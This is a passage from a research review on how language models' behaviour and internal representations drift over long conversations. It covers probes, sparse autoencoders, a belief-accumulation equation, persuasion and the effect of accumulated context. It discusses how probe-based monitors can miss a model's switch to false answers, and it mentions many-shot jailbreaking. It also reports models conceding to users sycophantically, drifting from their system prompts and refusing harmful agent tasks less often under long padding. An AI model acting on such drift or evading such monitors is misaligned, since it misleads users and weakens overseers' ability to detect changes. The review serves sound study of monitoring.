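For a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to play the game, p was 0.006, where guessing would give 0.5. But a probe trained on both ally and rival trials recovered the true bit perfectly from the same activations. A negative margin in a long conversation therefore isn't evidence that the model no longer represents the truth. The second probe needed labelled examples of deception, though. Because the prompt stated the bit, the probe may also have been detecting a retained copy of it.

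Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence has gaps. They studied few conversations, because each one needs its own questions. They read activations after the answer was in place, so the experiment can't show that the direction caused the model's answers. Asking the question may have changed the role the model was playing. They also didn't identify the mechanism behind the reversals.

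### Fitting a new direction at every turn

Researchers can also fit a new direction in each context and compare them, rather than following one direction through a conversation. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) did this for political roles in *Persona Perspectives*, using pairs of opposite words to build directions such as good–bad and liberal–conservative separately under each system prompt. In Llama 3.1 8B with no system prompt, these two directions were almost unrelated. After "Respond as an American liberal Democrat", the liberal end pointed partly towards good (cosine similarity 0.39). After the equivalent conservative prompt, it pointed towards bad (−0.47). Seven other models changed in similar ways.

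Kozlowski and colleagues had trained truth and morality classifiers without a role, and these classifiers then gave politically slanted readings on controversial statements. A single sentence caused this, so a fixed probe can become misleading without gradual drift.

In *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model start on opposite sides of a subjective question and discuss it for ten rounds. They used the activations at the point where a model states its choice to fit a direction for whether it agrees with the other copy's latest reply. When they fitted this direction separately at each turn, it shifted systematically with turn number. Each turn's direction was most similar to those of neighbouring turns, and the directions became more alike as the discussion went on.

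Suppose the direction that represents agreement rotates by 5° every turn. The directions at consecutive turns then have a cosine similarity of 0.996, so comparing each turn with the one before would show almost no change. But after 18 turns, the direction is at right angles to where it started. A probe that still used the direction from turn 1 would no longer detect agreement, however strong the agreement became.

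The experiment is far from showing that this happens. It lasted only ten rounds, and the directions settled instead of continuing to rotate. Some directions were also fitted to few examples. The researchers required only five examples of agreement and five of disagreement per turn, and for one model, Ministral, they ran out of examples after turn 4. Neighbouring turns come from the same discussions and share most of their text, which would make their fitted directions similar even if the underlying representation stayed the same.

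Refitting a probe can also create differences. Jayabahu tried 14 wordings of the game's system prompt on Llama 3.1 8B. Probes refitted for each wording ranked the rival trials correctly between 8% and 100% of the time, while a single fixed probe did so between 87.5% and 100% of the time. For one wording, the refitted probe scored 8% and the fixed one 98.6% on the same rival trials, although both were perfect on ally trials. But when the model had to work out the bit instead of reading it in the prompt, some fixed directions fell below chance while refitted ones recovered. Jayabahu recommends reporting results from both kinds of probe.

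Simhi and colleagues also fitted one direction across all turns and tracked the reading along it through individual discussions. On average, the reading switched between rising and falling at 54% to 71% of turns. Independent noise would switch about two thirds of the time, a random walk about half the time, and a steady drift almost never. With that much fluctuation, any slow trend would be hard to see in a single conversation, but averaged over many conversations, the reading usually rose towards agreement.

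On average, the probe's reading also lagged behind the model's stated choice. When one model changed its choice to match the other's, its reading still differed from that of models that had agreed from the start, and the gap shrank over the next three turns. The activations must have changed to produce the new answer, but the change didn't yet fully show up along this direction. In this case, the output would have given an earlier warning than the probe.

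### What sparse autoencoders assume

All of these directions start from a property that someone chose in advance. Sparse autoencoders are a popular alternative that finds directions without labels. They are small networks that rewrite an activation x as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Each dᵢ is a fixed direction, zᵢ is its strength at that token, and most of the strengths are zero. The network is trained to reproduce each activation closely with few features, and its training loss adds up the reconstruction errors and the penalties for using features over all tokens. Lubana and colleagues show that this amounts to assuming that the features at one token are independent of those at earlier tokens, and that the number of features needed doesn't depend on position.

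Real activations fit neither assumption, since they depend heavily on recent context and take more dimensions to describe as the text goes on. Lubana and colleagues found that the number of dimensions stayed nearly constant in artificial data whose statistics didn't depend on position.

If an activation has more dimensions than the number of features the autoencoder can use to represent it, two nearby activations may get different sets of features. A small, smooth drift could then look like one feature switching off and another switching on. It could also spread thinly over many features, with none changing enough to notice.

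Lubana and colleagues propose an alternative, temporal feature analysis, which uses attention over the earlier text to predict part of the current activation and applies a sparse autoencoder only to the rest. On stories, the predictable part matched the slow-moving half of the activations better than ordinary sparse autoencoders did, with a similarity of 0.75 compared with 0.35 to 0.37. In chats, the predictable part followed a smooth path and separated the user's words from the assistant's, while the ordinary features changed abruptly.

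But the chat test used only the first 350 tokens of each conversation, and most of those extracts contained a single turn. The method also worked less well in a deep layer of Llama, about 81% of the way through the model, near the depth where Simhi and colleagues read agreement. Its dictionary is fixed, like any other, so although the method can separate slow movement from fast, it doesn't guarantee that a feature means the same thing on turn 80 as on turn 1.

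### The same reading for a different answer

In the chakras example, suppose a monitor reads the classifier's score only for the answer the model gives. At the start, the model gives the true answers, "No" and "Yes", which score 3 and 2. After the conversation, it gives the false answers, "Yes" and "No", which also score 3 and 2. A step monitor, a level monitor and a monitor that adds up evidence over turns would all fail to detect the switch to false answers, because the scores are the same as before.

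Lampinen and colleagues didn't run such a monitor, but it would have failed on the pattern in their chakras result. Gemma got every topic question wrong, and the classifier scored the false answers as more factual overall, so a "factual" reading would have been little evidence that an answer was true.

Only someone who knows the true answers can detect the reversal from the margin, and that person could simply check what the model says. Control questions on general science wouldn't have helped much either, since Gemma still got 95% of those right. The questions need to be about the conversation's topic, which is hard to arrange in advance.

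## How many small updates add up to a changed answer

Many small steps can produce a reversal as complete as Gemma's on chakras. If every turn adds a little evidence for a different way of answering, the accumulated evidence can raise the probability of the new answer from almost 0 to almost 1.

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into an equation and tests it. The paper studies in-context learning, in which examples in the context change a model's answers.

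### From evidence to answers

The theory treats the model as weighing two explanations of the text so far. One is a latent concept c, meaning one that the text never states, such as "the speaker is a psychopath". The other, c′, is that the concept doesn't apply, which for a chat model usually means that the speaker is the normal assistant. The researchers use "belief" only to mean the probability of c, which they estimate from the model's answers.

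The odds of c are its probability divided by the probability of c′, so a probability of 2% means odds of 1 to 49. Bayes' rule gives the odds after reading a context x:

new odds = prior odds × p(x | c) / p(x | c′)

The prior odds are the odds before the model has read any examples. They are low for a psychopath because training discourages the answers a psychopath would give. The fraction is the evidence, which measures how much better c predicts the text than c′ does. If a psychopath is 1.22 times as likely as the assistant to give a particular answer, reading that answer multiplies the odds of a psychopath by 1.22.

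Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The log-odds start at a prior value, and each piece of evidence adds to them or subtracts from them. The sigmoid function then converts the log-odds L back into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

This S-shaped curve is steepest at L = 0, where the probability is 50%, and almost flat at both ends, so the same piece of evidence changes the probability far more near 50% than near 0% or 100%. Bigelow and colleagues assume that the model gives the answer matching the concept with exactly this probability.

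Their full equation for the log-odds is:

L = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the prior log-odds, N is the number of examples in the context, and γ sets how much evidence the examples carry. The exponent 1−α makes the evidence grow more slowly than N. If α is 0.5, for example, four times as many examples give only twice the evidence. Earlier research had found that a model's surprise at the n-th example falls roughly as A/n^α, whereas an ideal learner would count every matching example equally. Summing A/n^α over N examples gives about A·N^(1−α)/(1−α), so γ is A/(1−α).

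The remaining term, a·m, is the effect of steering with strength m. It rests on the assumption that the log-odds rise linearly as the activation moves along the concept's direction, so steering adds the same amount to the log-odds whatever the context contains. If this holds, the activation's projection onto that direction should also move slowly as evidence slowly accumulates.

### The test on five personas

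The researchers used five sets of 1,000 questions, each written to fit a persona: a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist, and someone who believes life has no meaning. Every question asks whether a statement is something the model would say. The persona would answer "Yes" to half and "No" to the other half, so the model couldn't match the persona by always giving the same answer.

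They filled the context with up to 128 of these questions, each followed by the persona's answer in the assistant's turn. Then they asked a new question and read the model's probabilities of "Yes" and "No" directly. They did this for 100 random sequences at each length and at a range of steering strengths. The main model was Llama 3.1 8B, and they repeated the test on Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

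As the number of examples grew, the share of answers matching the persona rose slowly, then quickly, and levelled off near 100%. Steering towards the persona shifted the whole curve towards fewer examples, and steering away shifted it towards more. The researchers fitted four numbers, a, b, γ and α, for each persona and model, each time leaving out a few neighbouring steering strengths and predicting the results for those. The average correlation between the predicted and actual probabilities was 0.98 for Llama and Qwen, and 0.97 for Gemma.

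That fit is very good, but the test held out steering strengths rather than context lengths, so it doesn't show that the equation can predict behaviour in long contexts from behaviour in short ones. Much of the data also lies on the flat part of the curve near 100%, which any S-shaped curve would fit.

A bigger problem for judging gradual change is that the researchers fitted the equation to averages over the 100 sequences, which they say it fits better than the raw data. As with the persona drift curves, a smooth average could hide sudden jumps at different points in different sequences. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* recalls the psychologist William Estes's early warning about this in studies of learning, and *Slow or sudden*, a neuroscience review, makes the same point about animals. The results therefore support the equation as a description of the average across many contexts, but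 they don't show that the probability rises smoothly in any one of them.

The steering term also has limits. Very strong steering in either direction pushed the answers towards 50%, whatever the context. The direction may also change. When the researchers computed the steering vector from contexts with more examples, its similarity to the original vector dropped suddenly after the first example. An additive term also cannot produce the reversed steering effect that Lampinen and colleagues found after the chakras conversation. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) argues that models represent beliefs on curved surfaces rather than along single straight lines. The straight-line assumption is probably an approximation that works over a limited range.

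### Forty turns without a large step

Suppose the log-odds of a new answer start at −4 and rise by 0.2 every turn. Each turn multiplies the odds by about 1.22, so 40 turns multiply them by almost 3,000.

| Turns so far | Log-odds | Probability of the new answer | Rise over the next turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 2% | 0.4 points |
| 10 | −2 | 12% | 2.3 points |
| 20 | 0 | 50% | 5.0 points |
| 30 | 2 | 88% | 1.9 points |
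| 40 | 4 | 98% | 0.3 points |

No turn adds more than about 5 percentage points, but if the model always gives its most likely answer, the user sees no change for 20 turns and then a complete switch. Someone looking for the cause would probably read the message at turn 20 and find nothing unusual. Deleting that message, or any earlier one, would only delay the switch by one turn. A change was localised if deleting one particular message prevents the switch for much longer, and cumulative if deleting any message has about the same small effect.

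Detecting a single step from the answers alone is expensive. A tester would have to return to the same point in the conversation and draw many answers. For a one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real rise, the number needed on each side is about:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Detecting a rise from 50% to 55% would take roughly 1,200 answers before the turn and 1,200 after it. Detecting the first step, from 1.8% to 2.2%, would take about 16,000 on each side. But the start and end of the conversation differ so much that one answer from each would show the switch about 96% of the time.

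A tester who can read the model's probabilities, as Bigelow and colleagues did, doesn't need to draw thousands of answers. But as with step monitors, ordinary variation between turns can easily hide a step of 0.2, though not the total change of 8.

The log-odds may also give an earlier warning than the answers. After 10 turns they have made a quarter of their total change, while the new answer is still rare. If a probe could measure them accurately from the activations, it could detect the drift well before the most likely answer changed. A probe might not manage this, because the agreement probe that Simhi and colleagues tested lagged behind the model's stated choice.

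The steady rise of 0.2 is a simplification, because in the fitted equation each new example counts for less than the one before. For example, if α = 0.5 and γ is set so that the probability still reaches 50% at turn 20, it reaches only 84% by turn 40 and 98% by turn 80. No step is larger than about 3 percentage points, so diminishing returns make the individual steps even harder to detect.

Setting L to zero gives the point at which the new answer becomes the likelier one:

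N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

In the version with α = 0.5, steering that adds 2 to the log-odds moves this point from turn 20 to turn 5, and steering that subtracts 2 delays it to turn 45. A modest internal change can therefore greatly shift when behaviour changes. The visible effect of an internal change depends on the starting point. In the original version, adding 0.4 to the log-odds at turn 19 changes the most likely answer, but the same addition at turn 5 only raises the new answer's probability from about 5% to 7%.

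Larger models may not take such small steps. Llama 3.1 70B started to match the personas after only a few examples. If the log-odds start at −4 and reach zero after four examples, they rise by an average of 1 per example. A rise of 1 from the midpoint takes the probability from 50% to 73%, which a few dozen answers before the rise and a few dozen after it would be enough to detect. In this kind of test, changes are therefore easier to detect in a model that learns faster from its context.

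### Reorganisation after a critical amount of context

Other research describes more sudden internal changes. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple" and "sand", on a 4 × 4 grid. They took a random walk between neighbouring words and gave Llama 3.1 8B the resulting list, but not the grid. Then they measured how much probability the model assigned to valid next words.

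The researchers averaged each word's activation over a recent window of text and added up the squared distances between words adjacent on the grid. As the list grew, this total fell, and a two-dimensional map of the activations came to look like the grid. The model's accuracy improved slowly at first and then, after a critical amount of context, much faster. The total distance reached its minimum shortly before the fast improvement began, so the internal change slightly preceded the change in output.

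In Park and colleagues' results, accuracy rises gradually, taking around a thousand words to reach about 90%. They call the reorganisation sudden, but only the slope of the accuracy curve changes abruptly. A monitor comparing one word with the next would therefore have little to detect. The sigmoid also predicts a critical amount of context, which would be 20 turns in the 40-turn example.

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) applied the belief equation to this task. They mixed walks over a grid with walks over a ring, and found that the model adopted the grid later as the ring's share of the context increased. When each supplied half the text, the activations contained both layouts, along separate directions. Copying activations from a grid context into a ring context moved the predictions towards the grid, so the internal state affected the output.

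It is less certain whether the visible map has that effect. ICLR Blogposts' *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* argues that the model solves the task mostly by copying. Some of its attention heads (the separate units that carry out attention) find earlier occurrences of the current word and predict whatever followed it. Disabling the 32 strongest of these heads cut accuracy from about 90% to 40%, while disabling 32 random heads only cut it to about 85%. Yet the map still looked like a grid with the copying heads disabled. It may be a by-product of other heads that mix each word's activation with that of the word before it, which in a random walk is always a neighbour. This doesn't yet explain why the map takes so long to appear. Kowalyshyn and colleagues think the model uses copying and a representation of the whole layout in parallel.

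The opposite mismatch also occurred when Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) gave similar walks to three sizes of Gemma 3 and the open model OLMo 2 in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*. The models often failed when they had to continue a walk from the user's message in their reply, even though their activations reflected the layout about as well as when they succeeded. In some cases, the layout appeared in the activations early but faded as the context grew.

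So the behaviour under test can stay the same through a large, measurable reorganisation, or change a lot while the measured pattern stays the same. Another of Park and colleagues' tests shows how a monitor could measure the wrong directions. They arranged the days of the week around a ring in a scrambled order. The usual order still dominated the two main directions of variation, and the new order appeared only in the third and fourth. Yet given enough context, the model followed the new order.

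### When persuasion becomes visible

Persuasive dialogues are closer to ordinary conversation than word lists are. In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) trained a probe on Llama 3.2 3B to predict whether a dialogue ends in successful persuasion, and tested it after each turn on two collections of dialogues. In the dialogues written by GPT-4, the probe worked poorly until the last one or two turns of about ten. In the dialogues where one person tries to persuade another to donate to charity, it did best at turns 8 to 12 of about 20.

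Llama was reading other speakers' dialogues, so the probe's peaks don't measure changes in Llama's own answers. The peaks also come at the points where the person being persuaded usually announces a decision, so they could appear even if persuasion was gradual. In the 40-turn example, a model that always gives its most likely answer would announce its new position at turn 20, after 20 turns of steady movement, and a probe that detects the announcement would put all of the change there. The late peak in the GPT-4 dialogues may also reflect how they were written, since the listener usually stays sceptical until the end.

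The probe sometimes responded to tone as well. In one failed attempt, its estimate of success rose when the speakers exchanged friendly goodbyes.

A newer study, *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026), found a more gradual pattern. It used three probes to track how far the listener felt heard, found the arguments effective and was moving towards acceptance. With a trained persuader, all three readings rose from about −1 to about +0.7 by the middle of the conversation. Readings for dialogues that ended in acceptance diverged from the others within two or three turns, long before the outcome. However, the curves are averages, which can make sudden shifts in individual dialogues look gradual. The researchers had also used the probes' readings as a reward when training the persuader, so the rise was partly a result of that training.

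*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) examined five-turn conversations in which a simulated user pressed a model on disputed opinions. The model usually conceded points from the first turn when the user debated it, but tended to start neutral and give way later when the user asked directly for its opinion. Another model classified each turn with labels such as "neutral" or "agree", so even a smooth change in the underlying probability could only appear as a jump between categories within a single conversation.

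Most other studies compare beliefs only before and after, so they can't show how small updates add up. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) criticises research on persuading people for this, and instead asks its participants for a numerical belief after every turn. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) measures shifts in language models, but it too defines a shift as the difference between answers with and without the accumulated context.

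### Uniform examples and real conversations

The persona test is nearly ideal for gradual accumulation because every example has the same format, concerns the same trait and pushes the model in the same direction. Real conversations contain jokes, corrections, changes of subject and many messages irrelevant to the eventual answer. If only one turn in five added the 0.2 of evidence from the 40-turn example, the switch would come at turn 100.

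In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) draw the same contrast, describing learning from lists of examples as fairly steady and learning from free text as much more irregular. To study the second kind, they gave Llama 3.1 8B short stories one sentence at a time, and after each sentence asked it to rate how happy, sad or frightening the story was. In one story, the happiness rating fell when the hero dropped into a hole, sadness rose when he found frightened creatures trapped below, and both reversed after he rescued them. A linear probe predicted the ratings well from activations recorded before the model saw the question. The internal readings therefore rose and fell with the events of the story and didn't drift steadily.

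The belief equation can describe uneven evidence if each turn makes its own positive, negative or zero contribution. Suppose the contributions still average 0.2 but vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. After 40 turns the log-odds still average 4, but with a standard deviation of 6.3. In about a quarter of conversations, they would still favour the old answer. Individual steps would often be large enough to notice, but most would reverse later, so noticing them would be little help in predicting where the conversation was heading.

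A single message can also carry a great deal of evidence. An instruction that adds 5 to the log-odds would raise the probability from 2% to 73% in one turn. Under the theory, change can be gradual or sudden, depending on how the evidence is spread over the conversation.

The equation also leaves out the fact that in real conversations the model writes its own earlier answers. In the persona test, the researchers wrote them to match the persona. In an ordinary conversation, nearly all the early answers would come from the normal assistant, so they would count as evidence against the persona and slow the drift. Once the new answer became common, the model's replies would count as evidence for the persona, and the change would speed up.

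Chance could matter near the midpoint, where the two answers are about equally likely. *Blink of an eye* (2025) describes "critical windows", a few steps in the generation of a text or image that settle some feature of the final result. In a language model, the first few tokens of a reply can determine whether it complies with a harmful request. A few randomly sampled tokens could therefore settle which answer the model gives near the midpoint, and that answer then stays in the context as evidence for every later turn.

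Some uses of language models come close to the uniform case. In many-shot jailbreaking, an attacker fills the context with dozens or hundreds of examples of an assistant behaving badly. The persona questions come from research on this attack. An agent that repeats one kind of task for hours, or a user who keeps asking for reassurance about the same belief, could unintentionally produce a similar run of one-sided evidence.

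## How answers and actions change as context accumulates

A debate or a long political book can also fill a model's context with text that mostly supports one side. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues measured how much such text changes what a model says and does. They asked a model a question, gave it a task that filled its context, and then asked the question again.

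They recorded stated beliefs and actions. A stated belief was a choice between two opposing statements, such as one for and one against gun control. An action was a tool call that implied a position. For example, a model that says it supports veganism may or may not choose a vegan restaurant. Another model judged which position each action implied.

In the debate and persuasion tasks, two models discussed either a moral dilemma or a request that one had accepted and the other had refused. In the reading task, the model read up to 80,000 words of political writing. In the research task, it searched for material on the same subjects itself. Each cell below gives the percentage of stated beliefs that changed, then the percentage of actions that changed. The persuasion column covers only persuasion with factual information, one of five techniques the researchers tried.

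| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |

A model's answers can change by chance, without any drift. If a model picks one side 90% of the time, asking it the same question twice will produce different answers 18% of the time, even if nothing happens in between. The direction of the changes helps to distinguish drift from random variation. GPT-5 changed 13.5% of its stated beliefs after reading, but the net movement towards the text's side was only 7.2 percentage points for conservative texts and 1.4 for progressive ones, so about a third of the changes must have gone the other way. The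 persuasion result is harder to attribute to chance, because random variation alone would change at most half of two-way choices on average, and GPT-5 changed 72.7% of them.

Geng and colleagues also varied the length of the persuasion from two to ten rounds. Stated beliefs changed early and then roughly levelled off, while actions kept changing as the rounds continued. Anyone who checked only the model's stated beliefs would have concluded too early that it had stopped changing. The belief equation would produce this pattern if actions started further from their tipping point, but the researchers didn't test that.

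The effect of reading length depended on the text. The researchers gave four models 5,000, 20,000 or 80,000 tokens from two conservative and two progressive books, chosen because they had produced observable changes. Reading more of the conservative books generally produced a larger shift, which was still growing at 80,000 tokens. Most of the change from the progressive books appeared by 5,000 tokens, and a model that hadn't shifted by then usually didn't shift later. A likely reason is that the models already leaned progressive and had less room to move that way. Three lengths are too few to show whether the conservative shift grew smoothly or jumped between 20,000 and 80,000 tokens.

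It is also unclear which parts of a book changed the model's answers. The researchers used text embeddings to find the sentences closest to each survey topic, and then hid them. For Grok 4 and a selection of conservative texts, the full text changed 90% of the answers, with or without the 200 closest sentences hidden. They conclude that the general framing matters more than specific information. But the 50 closest sentences on their own also changed 90%, so in this case either part of the text was enough without the other.

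Deleting messages one at a time does not reliably identify cumulative change. Removing any one message makes little difference when many messages each contribute slightly, but also when several would each be enough to cause the whole change.

The study measured only outputs and left the models' internal representations to future work. It therefore shows that accumulated text can change answers and actions, but not which internal change was involved. It also does not establish why a long context has this effect. The main candidates are the context's length, the model's own earlier replies, and weaker attention to the original instructions.

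### Length alone

To test the effect of length, researchers need a control that makes the conversation longer without adding anything that bears on the answer. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) built one for *When Users Change Their Minds*, a study of users who add, replace and withdraw requirements over many turns before asking for the result. In the control, the user gave the final requirements in the first turn, then spent the same number of turns confirming that nothing had changed. The total length of the user's messages was also similar.

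The researchers ran this control on one model, Qwen3.5-122B, with 125 tasks. The average score was 0.778 when the model got the final task in a single turn, 0.734 with the neutral turns, and 0.469 when the requirements changed along the way. The extra turns account for only 0.044 of the total loss of 0.309, or about a seventh.

Even that small loss came from one type of task:

| Task | Single turn | Neutral turns | Changing requirements |
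|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 0.952 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Database queries | 0.952 | 0.952 | 0.571 |
| Short coding problems | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.400 |
| All 125 tasks | 0.778 | 0.734 | 0.469 |

In maths, the neutral turns caused the entire drop in score, which the researchers attribute to the model committing to an answer too early. In every other group, neutral turns changed the score by less than 0.03. There were only 21 maths problems, so the size of the effect in maths is uncertain.

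The old requirements seem to make the model's answers worse even when it also has the right ones. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues inserted the exact final requirements just before the model's last answer but left the earlier conversation in place. The average score rose from 0.367 to 0.549, still well below the single-turn score of 0.778.

Eight models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all did worse when they had to work out the final task from a changing conversation. They fully solved 58% to 64% of the tasks in a single turn, but 18% to 26% in the hardest conversations. The researchers ran the neutral control on only one of the eight, so length may matter more for the other seven. Apart from the revisions, the control also differs from the changing conversations by giving all the requirements at the start instead of gradually.

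The neutral conversations were short by current standards, with user messages totalling about 13,000 characters, or roughly 3,000 tokens. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added as many as 200,000 tokens of padding to requests for an AI agent to carry out harmful tasks, such as fraud. In their main test, the padding was random tokens placed after the request, so it contained no argument for or against complying.

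The models' refusal rates moved in different directions. GPT-4.1-nano's rose from about 5% without padding to about 40% with 200,000 tokens of it. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, but to about half its starting rate according to the results section. GPT-5 kept refusing at a high rate. DeepSeek V3.1 refused slightly less at first, then much more as the padding approached the longest context it can handle.

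These changes are hard to interpret as changes in safety alone, because the padding also made some models much less capable. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and Grok 4 Fast's fell to zero. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. Grok refused less often, but it wasn't more dangerous in this test because it also became worse at completing the harmful tasks.

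The kind of padding also mattered. GPT-4.1-nano did better with novels and Wikipedia articles than with random tokens, and it did worst with descriptions of other tasks. Length alone can therefore change a model's behaviour, at least at tens of thousands of tokens, but not in the same direction for every model. Because the padding was added in one block, the experiment can't show whether the same change would build up gradually over many turns.

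### The model's own replies

A model's earlier replies, including any mistakes, stay in its context. *Same Evidence, Different Answers* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied this by splitting problems into pieces and having a simulated user reveal one piece per turn. The model replied after each piece, often guessing at something it hadn't been told yet.

On 103 maths problems, Qwen3-8B was right 90.2% of the time when it got the whole problem in one message, and 87.4% of the time when it got the problem in pieces, all in one message. When the pieces arrived over several turns, with its own replies in between, its accuracy fell to 65.9%. The wording and order of the pieces therefore accounted for only 2.8 percentage points of the drop, and spreading them over a conversation accounted for the other 21.5.

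To test whether the replies were responsible, the researchers replaced each one with neutral text of the same length in tokens, made of phrases such as "Message received". They left the system prompt, the user's messages and the order of the turns unchanged. Then they compared the model's next-token predictions for its final answer with those it made when given the whole problem in one message.

They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

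D = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

Here p(y) is the probability of token y after the conversation, q(y) is its probability after the single complete message, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. The divergence is zero if the two sets of predictions are identical. For two possible tokens with probabilities of 50% and 50% after the conversation and 90% and 10% after the single message, it is about 0.51. The neutral replies lowered the divergence, so the model's original replies had moved its predictions away from those it made after the single message.

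Replacing the model's replies within the same conversation gives stronger evidence of a causal link than a correlation would, because the problem, the user's messages and the length stay the same. Any difference in the predictions must then come from what the replies said. If the researchers had only compared conversations with and without early wrong guesses, the first group would probably have contained harder problems, which lead to both bad guesses and wrong final answers.

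A second test looked at the answer more directly. For each case, Lin and colleagues calculated a margin:

m = log p(correct answer) − log p(the model's own earlier wrong answer)

In 324 of 537 cases the margin was zero or negative, meaning the model gave its earlier mistake at least as much probability as the correct answer. Hiding the parts of its replies that contained such commitments raised the margin in these cases by 0.861 on average, which multiplies the ratio of the correct answer's probability to the mistake's by about 2.4 for each token of the answer. In the other 213 cases, the margin hardly changed (+0.005).

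Some of that contrast could come from how the researchers chose the groups. If an edit moved margins up and down at random, the cases that started lowest would tend to rise and those that started highest would tend to fall. The highest cases didn't fall, so the choice of groups can't explain the whole effect.

The largest effect came from a planted wrong answer. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B a complete problem, followed by an assistant message that claimed to have solved it and stated a wrong answer. When they then asked for the final answer, accuracy fell from 90.2% to 33.0%. A wrong hint inside the user's message lowered accuracy to 63.1%. The two messages were worded differently, so the results don't show that the model is influenced more by its own messages than by the user's.

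Training can make a model less sensitive to its earlier replies. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B so that its predictions at the end of a conversation stayed close to those it had made when given the complete problem. Its accuracy in the conversations rose from 65.9% to 82.5%, while its accuracy on complete problems stayed at 90.2%. With the planted mistake, it still answered correctly 89.3% of the time.

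These results show that a model's own words can change its later answers, but not that the effect builds up slowly. A single planted message lowered accuracy by 57 percentage points. In the ordinary conversations, one early wrong guess that stayed in the context could also have caused most of the drop in performance. The researchers measured the margin only at the end, so they can't tell whether the error appeared suddenly or grew over time.

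Zhang and colleagues' maths result fits this explanation. If the model committed to a wrong answer in the first turn, it could repeat the mistake in its reply to each neutral message that followed.

A model's confidence might change in the same way even when nobody argues with the model. In *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, Harshavardhan (2026) asked models a question and then made four neutral requests, such as asking for more detail. As a control, Harshavardhan asked the same model the same question five times, each time in an empty context. Any change across these repeats must be noise, because the model has no access to its earlier answers.

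The changes in stated confidence were small and differed between models. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence fell by 0.032 over the conversation and by 0.004 across the repeats. GPT-5.2's rose by 0.007, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's hardly changed. Only Claude's result was statistically significant, and nearly all of it came from five open-ended questions, where its confidence fell by 0.094. With 15 questions per model, the evidence is weak even for Claude.

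The study also reports that calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, changed differently in conversations and in repeats. For Gemini, it was still about 0.33 at the end of the conversation but fell from 0.327 to 0.005 between the first and second repeats. Harshavardhan interprets this as a natural improvement that conversation prevents. But the model had no memory of earlier repeats, so it couldn't have improved with practice. Such a large fall in the repeats, which were the control, suggests that the measure is unreliable, in which case it can't show drift in the conversations either.

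Agents that repeat similar steps may be especially prone to copying themselves. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) describes agents attending to the matching positions in their earlier replies. Training that reduced this attention also improved the agent's performance. The researchers call this attention pattern a plausible mechanism for errors to accumulate, but say they haven't proved it is the cause.

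### Fading attention to the instructions

As a conversation grows, the model may use its original instructions less. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proposed this in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They gave each of two copies of a chatbot its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French", and had them talk to each other for eight turns. At each turn they replaced the user's message with a test question and used a short program to score how well the reply followed the system prompt.

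In 200 conversations between two copies of Llama 2 70B, the model gradually stopped following its own system prompt and began to follow the other copy's, which it could only infer from the conversation. It also drifted from its own prompt when the other copy had none, so competing instructions weren't the only cause.

The researchers then measured how much attention the system prompt received as the model wrote. For a prompt of P tokens, the share at position t is:

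π(t) = Σ wₜⱼ, summed over the P tokens of the prompt

If the model paid equal attention to every token, the prompt's share of attention would be P/t and would shrink smoothly as the text grew. In the attention head they plotted, from a smaller Llama 2 model, the share stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between turns. They attribute this to the model's own words producing activations similar to the prompt's, while the user's words introduce new ones. If so, the prompt loses attention mainly in steps, one for each user message, which may be large enough to detect.

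Li and colleagues say this shows only that attention and instruction-following decline together. They then raised the share of attention on the system prompt from π to πᵏ, with k between 0 and 1, and reduced the rest to match. With k = 0.5, a share of 10% becomes about 32%. The change made the model follow its instructions better but somewhat lowered its score on a general knowledge test. Extra attention could strengthen an instruction regardless of what had weakened it, so the improvement doesn't prove that fading attention caused the drift.

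A newer experiment looked at the activations. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, gave a model two different prompts followed by the same human-written text, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. Since the later text was identical, any remaining difference had to come from the prompts. It shrank roughly as a power of the number of tokens since the prompt:

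difference ∝ t^(−α)

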